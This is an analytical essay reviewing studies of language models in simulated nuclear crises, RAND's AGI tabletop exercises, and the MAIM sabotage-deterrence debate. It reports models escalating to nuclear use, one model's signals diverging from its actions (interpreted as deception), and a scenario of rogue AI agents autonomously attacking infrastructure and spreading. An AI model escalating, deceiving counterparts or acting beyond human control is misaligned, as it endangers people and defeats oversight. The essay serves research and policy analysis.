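Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies this figure to nuclear signalling in its headline and to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* also applies it to both.

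The confusion begins in Payne's paper. In his results section, he reports that both sides signalled in 95 per cent of games and that crossing the tactical threshold was less common. Later he gives 95 per cent for games with tactical nuclear use. Both figures can be right, because each means 20 games out of 21. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the second count as 20 games in which at least one side used a tactical weapon. The exception appears to be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

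Tactical use was less common when counted by player instead of by game. Based on the percentages in the table, 32 of 42 players crossed that threshold, compared with 41 who signalled. Payne counts any action worth 450 or more as use, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats, so a player could cross the threshold without firing anything.

### Deadlines, concessions and the rules for winning

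Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of its six with deadlines.

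Payne infers that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He sensibly recommends testing models under different time limits. The cause of the escalation is less certain, because the timed games also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about nervous allies and rising powers, while the timed ones included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

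No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear moves usually failed to make an opponent back down. Payne reports that opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent at the tactical threshold. The exact rate for tactical use is unclear, because an appendix gives 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) and his blog post *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gives 25 per cent.

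The rules explain much of this. On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. A player who makes a concession therefore loses territory unless the opponent concedes at least as much. Threats to destroy cities have limited effect on territory until one side crosses the tactical threshold. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose full strategic war on the same turn. Payne hid the numerical values, but the models could see how the territorial balance changed.

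The prompts also discouraged backing down. The models were told in one prompt that it would cause a cascade of defections by allies, and in another that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In Payne's game one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have little to gain by retreating together, as Washington and Moscow did in 1962. Because the game punished concessions, the unused concessions are weak evidence about what the same models would advise if both countries could be better off by giving way.

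### Did the models reason like Kahn?

Payne reports that the models reasoned about thresholds and graduated responses without detailed instruction, and regards this reasoning as spontaneous. They wrote about ladders and rungs, and Claude wrote that its opponents "have escalation dominance because they're willing to accept higher risks than I am".

But he also says that the prompts contained the phrases "escalation control" and "action rung", and that models train on a good deal of strategic writing. A model that is given Kahn's vocabulary in a nuclear crisis and replies in the same vocabulary is continuing a familiar kind of text, which does not show that it worked out Kahn's ideas from the situation. Payne answers a related objection, about the Cold War setting, by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently under the same descriptions. That is good evidence that the wording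 did not determine the outcome, but it does not show how the models would have reasoned without it. Running the games again without those phrases and with different scoring could test this.

Payne's claim to have validated escalation dominance is weaker still. Claude won its open-ended games by being more willing to escalate, and Payne takes this as support for Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. But the scoring rule gives territory to whichever side escalates further, so the rule largely determines the result.

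The models seem to have treated thresholds rather differently from Kahn, who cared most about first nuclear use. Payne says at one point that all three models treated first use as a distinct threshold, but elsewhere that they treated tactical nuclear weapons as an extension of conventional escalation and placed the real firebreak below all-out war.

The evidence of deception has a similar problem. Claude matched its signals to its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But by his account of the procedure, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, so a false signal could affect a player's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied.

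### Are these war games?

Payne told Axios that people already use models for "decision support" and that this will grow, so it is worth knowing how they handle a crisis. He does not propose letting them make nuclear decisions. He also thinks models could become a research tool for exploring how deterrence fails, because they can play thousands of games, far more than any researcher could arrange with diplomats and generals. But he says researchers must first establish where the models' choices match human ones. His own tournament could not do this because it had no human players.

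Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published by the defence website War on the Rocks, call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as war games. They argue that war games are a way to study human judgment under pressure, while games between models produce data about the models. Human players bring professional habits and unspoken beliefs, which the discussion afterwards helps to reveal. Panda and Reddie would rather have models write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's replies, and search the transcripts for patterns.

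Panda and Reddie are right that we cannot infer from Payne's results how a human president would respond to a tactical nuclear strike. But this does not weaken Payne's first argument, because a government that takes advice from a model needs data about that model, and Panda and Reddie accept that such research has value.

Their explanation for the escalation is plausible but untested. They say that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This could explain a general tendency to escalate, and Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar. It does not explain why GPT-5.2, which presumably learned from much the same literature, was so restrained in Payne's open-ended games.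 Payne suspects that safety training held it back. Panda and Reddie attribute nearly the opposite view to him, that such training makes models escalate.

### Other models and other designs

Two later studies suggest that a model's readiness to use nuclear weapons depends heavily on how someone asks.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the crisis to a single move. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win. Touchent ran every combination of model, language and situation 30 times.

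GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in every English run, even when it was already ahead by 55 per cent of the resources to 10, which suggests that it does not use them only when it faces defeat. Three other models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every condition, and Gemini 3 Flash in at least 68 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English unless it was losing.

Japanese prompts made the Claude models more cautious. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. A larger Gemini model also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but the five models most prone to launch hardly changed.

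Touchent attributes the effect to the language in which a model reasons. With an English prompt and a comfortable lead, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when told to analyse the problem in English, and 37 per cent when told to do so in Japanese. With neither instruction, however, it launched 40 per cent of the time. Much of the gap therefore comes from the instruction to write an analysis in English, which more than doubled the launch rate. An official deciding how to phrase a request would have no reason to expect the wording to have this effect.

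In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put real countries in the decision-maker's role. No model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its escalation answers, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

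The gap between this result and Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted answers and Payne counted games. His games averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap could come from the models, the scoring, or the way one side's escalation provokes the other's, which a single question cannot measure.

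Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. The models gave the same answer all five times for 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne had each pair of rivals play a given scenario about once, so his results cannot show how often a crisis would end differently if replayed.

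## Exercises and strategies for advanced AI

Other recent exercises keep human players and make advanced AI the cause of the crisis. Several come from RAND, where Kahn worked, and they resemble the games and scenarios of his time. Neither fact shows that the designers borrowed from Kahn, since RAND is a large institution and role-play is a common format, and the people they cite are better evidence of his influence.

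### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND runs tabletop exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. In a tabletop exercise, people discuss a scripted crisis, often in assigned roles. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux, et al., 2025) describes RAND's format. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation beforehand. In many sessions they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they debate what to recommend. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

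By late 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, who works on the exercises. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports a total in the hundreds. The designers kept the sessions short so that many different people could play, which made the games less immersive than RAND's month-long game with diplomats in 1956.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players first learn of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

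In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so players in every run wanted faster ways to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

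In the second turn, all four groups wanted to work with other governments, including China's, and to attack the rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, though they did not know what would work. Many players doubted that the government could respond effectively. Smith and colleagues report that the players' priorities were to have, before the crisis, a way to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed response plan.

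The players demanded attribution partly because the designers withheld the attacker's identity. The clash between the two China policies is more informative, because it shows how a wrong guess could rule out the right response. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. The players' discussions can reveal gaps in a plan, but they are poor evidence of what a real cabinet would do. RAND may rerun the scenario with players who can identify the attacker quickly, which would help show whether this changes their advice.

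Smith and colleagues credit RAND's older "Day After" method as their inspiration and cite a 2003 RAND book that explains it. They do not cite Kahn or the Cold War Games of the 1950s. Girven introduces the series with Norbert Wiener rather than Kahn. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The players improvised their options against the rogue AI. These options look like a small escalation ladder, but nobody can use a ladder to bargain with an opponent that does not communicate.

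Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report six runs of a crisis closer to a Cold War arms race. American intelligence learns that China has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. The main finding was that the government needed a way to check such claims and a framework for dealing with the companies.

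The players' advice depended on whether they expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected this favoured aggressive measures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. The exercise could not establish whether the advantage would last, and much of the strategic argument about AI depends on that question.

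Players in two of RAND's 2026 exercises had trouble identifying thresholds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants responded to a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. They debated where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might lie. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior German, Dutch and French officials handled a crisis in which criminals exploit a government-backed AI model. The officials spent so long debating whether they faced a national crisis that they wanted governments to agree on the triggers beforehand. A government would use such a trigger to decide when to change its own procedures. Kahn's thresholds were harder to make work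 because an opponent had to recognise them too.

Some of the exercises have little to do with Kahn's subject. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption. In nearly every one, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets could cope.

### Companies as players and scenarios as tests

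In Two Moonshots the American company is part of the script, so it cannot change its mind or bargain. The game Intelligence Rising has roles for companies as well as governments. Four or more sides, such as China, the United States, Google and Tencent, race towards advanced AI. The designers began in 2018 with completely unstructured role-play and gave the game a full set of rules at a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2019. RAND's two divisions had disagreed in the 1950s about how much structure a game needs. Any game designer has to settle that question, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the designers borrowed from RAND.

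The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with its own gaming lab, has studied the same rivalry through analysis. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) sets out a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Such a framework can list the ways a country might gain power, whereas players in a game have to react when a rival tries one of them.

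The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, argues for written scenarios. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of superhuman AI that draws partly on war games. They aimed for accuracy, which Kahn did not claim for his scenarios. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* also proposes that anyone with a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests.

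A plan to "beat China" to AGI, for example, does not specify what the United States would do with a year's lead. A scenario writer has to choose whether the United States attacks China's programme, buys China off or waits. The group also wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but found that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. The writers added a crash programme to build it, which changed what they thought governments should do now.

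This example is convincing because the missing technology would undermine the pause no matter how likely the rest of the story was. The method is less good at showing whether governments would agree to a pause, since the writer decides that too. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) apply the method to their own proposal in *AI 2040*, in which the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They present the deal as a recommendation and only its later effects as a prediction. They admit that a plausible story doesn't by itself justify a policy, and that writing one can make the writers too confident in it.

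Kahn and Wiener had also asked what each actor could do at every step to change the outcome. In its argument for scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project compares the method to the way generals spell out competing plans for an invasion, without naming Kahn or RAND.

### MAIM and its escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) invoke Kahn in the introduction to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that countries once needed a nuclear strategy to survive and now need one for superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their bibliography lists *On Thermonuclear War* but not *On Escalation*, the book with the 44 rungs. They therefore acknowledge Kahn as a nuclear strategist, but the citation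 does not show that they modelled their ladder on his.

The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning:

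1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might dominate every other state, perhaps even by overcoming their nuclear deterrents.
2. Rivals could not trust its promises not to do so.
3. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research on their successors. This could turn a small lead into a decisive one, or end with nobody in control.
4. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait, and they could do so, because it needs enormous data centres and most AI companies have poor security.

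The ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance which activities would bring which response. A state could then begin low on the ladder to show that it objects and is willing to go further. If the other side carried on, it would reveal its intentions. They argue that the alternative is frightened states attacking without any agreed steps.

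The lower steps are poor ways to send a message. Espionage works best if the target never notices it, and a company whose training run fails may blame a software fault. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter regardless of who is behind it. That is true of the general risk, but a state cannot signal its discomfort through an act that nobody traces to it. The players in Robot Insurgency also chose very different responses depending on whom they blamed, so a government that blamed the wrong country for sabotage could retaliate against it.

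The top of the ladder is far more dangerous than its position on a short list suggests. Kahn put attacks on either superpower's homeland above local nuclear war, beyond his "central sanctuary" threshold. He had nuclear attacks in mind, and a conventional missile would do much less damage, but it would still be an attack by one nuclear power on another's territory.

### The dispute over observation, red lines and deterrence

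Progress in AI is harder to observe than missile silos, which satellites can count. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because a new algorithm can achieve more with less hardware. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose performance and low cost surprised American policymakers in January 2025. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or it might miss an important breakthrough. Research is also spread across many laboratories, and the spying needed to follow it could help a rival catch up.

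Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is partly fair, since governments would spy and worry anyway. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence, which would make a mistaken report more likely to lead to an attack. As a remedy, they propose inspections and other verification, which they expect states to accept gradually under the pressure of deterrence.

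Other critics say MAIM has no clear red line, the point at which a rival would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if a recursion would be faster.

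Another difficulty is that the boundary is much less clear than first nuclear use. AI can take over research one task at a time, and an outsider may not be able to tell when people stop contributing. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can tolerate such ambiguity. They point out that no rival has brought down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. Ambiguity may have helped, but rivals could have had other reasons for leaving the grid alone.

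The most serious objection is that a state may have little more to lose by defying the threat than by complying. In a RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state loses its AI project whether it stops work or a rival destroys the project, so it is about as badly off either way. Suppose a government values winning at 20 times what it would spend on trying, and would lose only the project in a successful attack. Trying is then worthwhile on average unless sabotage succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time. To deter that government, a rival would need extremely reliable sabotage or a threat to something besides the project.

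Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods, and its refusal to negotiate would warn others. Slowing and exposing a project are real benefits, but they do not show that the threat would prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state expecting such a strong response would not, in practice, race at all costs. That depends on how much its leaders fear coming second, a judgment that divided RAND's players in Two Moonshots.

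In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether China or the United States could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart. They also think retaliation would be less reliable than it is between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals act before the project succeeds. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But China and the United States, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

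*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to contrast nuclear deterrence with an AGI race. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of attempting it. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *D* is 100 and *I* is negligible, the prize must exceed 100 when π is one half, and 900 when π is one tenth. Forces that can survive an attack lower π, which makes waiting safer. The paper argues that the loser of an AGI race has no second strike, and that the side that waited also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI.

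This weakens the comparison with mutual assured destruction, but it supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that rivals would be tempted to act early. They call the nuclear parallel "pedagogical" and base their argument on the features of AI. The disagreement has continued since their reply. *AI 2040* includes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", but combines it with an international deal under which all AI research is public. The deal would make rivals' progress much easier to observe, and it requires from the start the openness that Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to produce over time.

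### Kahn's assumptions and a technology that is still changing

Kahn's account of a war that nobody wants fits the AI race better than his ladder does. Arnold describes two countries that suspect each other of nearing superintelligence and have much the same fear of being struck first. Kahn's remedy was for governments to protect their forces, but Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable, because a well-protected project would be harder to deter. This vulnerability is less frightening than the kind Kahn feared, because a state that lost its data centres would still have its nuclear weapons. That would be much less reassuring if superintelligence could make those weapons useless.

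A ladder also gives governments places to stop and talk. In Kahn's crises, they mostly fought over territory or allies with weapons they already had, so a pause did not usually give either side what it was fighting for. If a state pauses after sabotaging an AI project, the developer can repair the damage and continue, and may be stronger when talks resume. The state that paused could then lose the advantage Kahn called escalation dominance. For the pause to favor neither side, both would have to stop work, and each would need a way to verify that the other had stopped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that hostile acts short of war, if carried out by AI, could turn a minor crisis into a major war, skipping the rungs between.

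Private companies make control harder still. Kahn knew that governments could lose control of their forces, but those forces belonged to the government. A government warned about an AI project may first have to find out what one of its country's companies has built. The European officials in RAND's exercise had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model, and acting against a company that their state had funded meant admitting their own failure. Even a government that wanted to back down would need the company to comply. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* also notes that it is unclear whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets if a military relied on their systems. States could face that question on MAIM's ladder before any war had begun.
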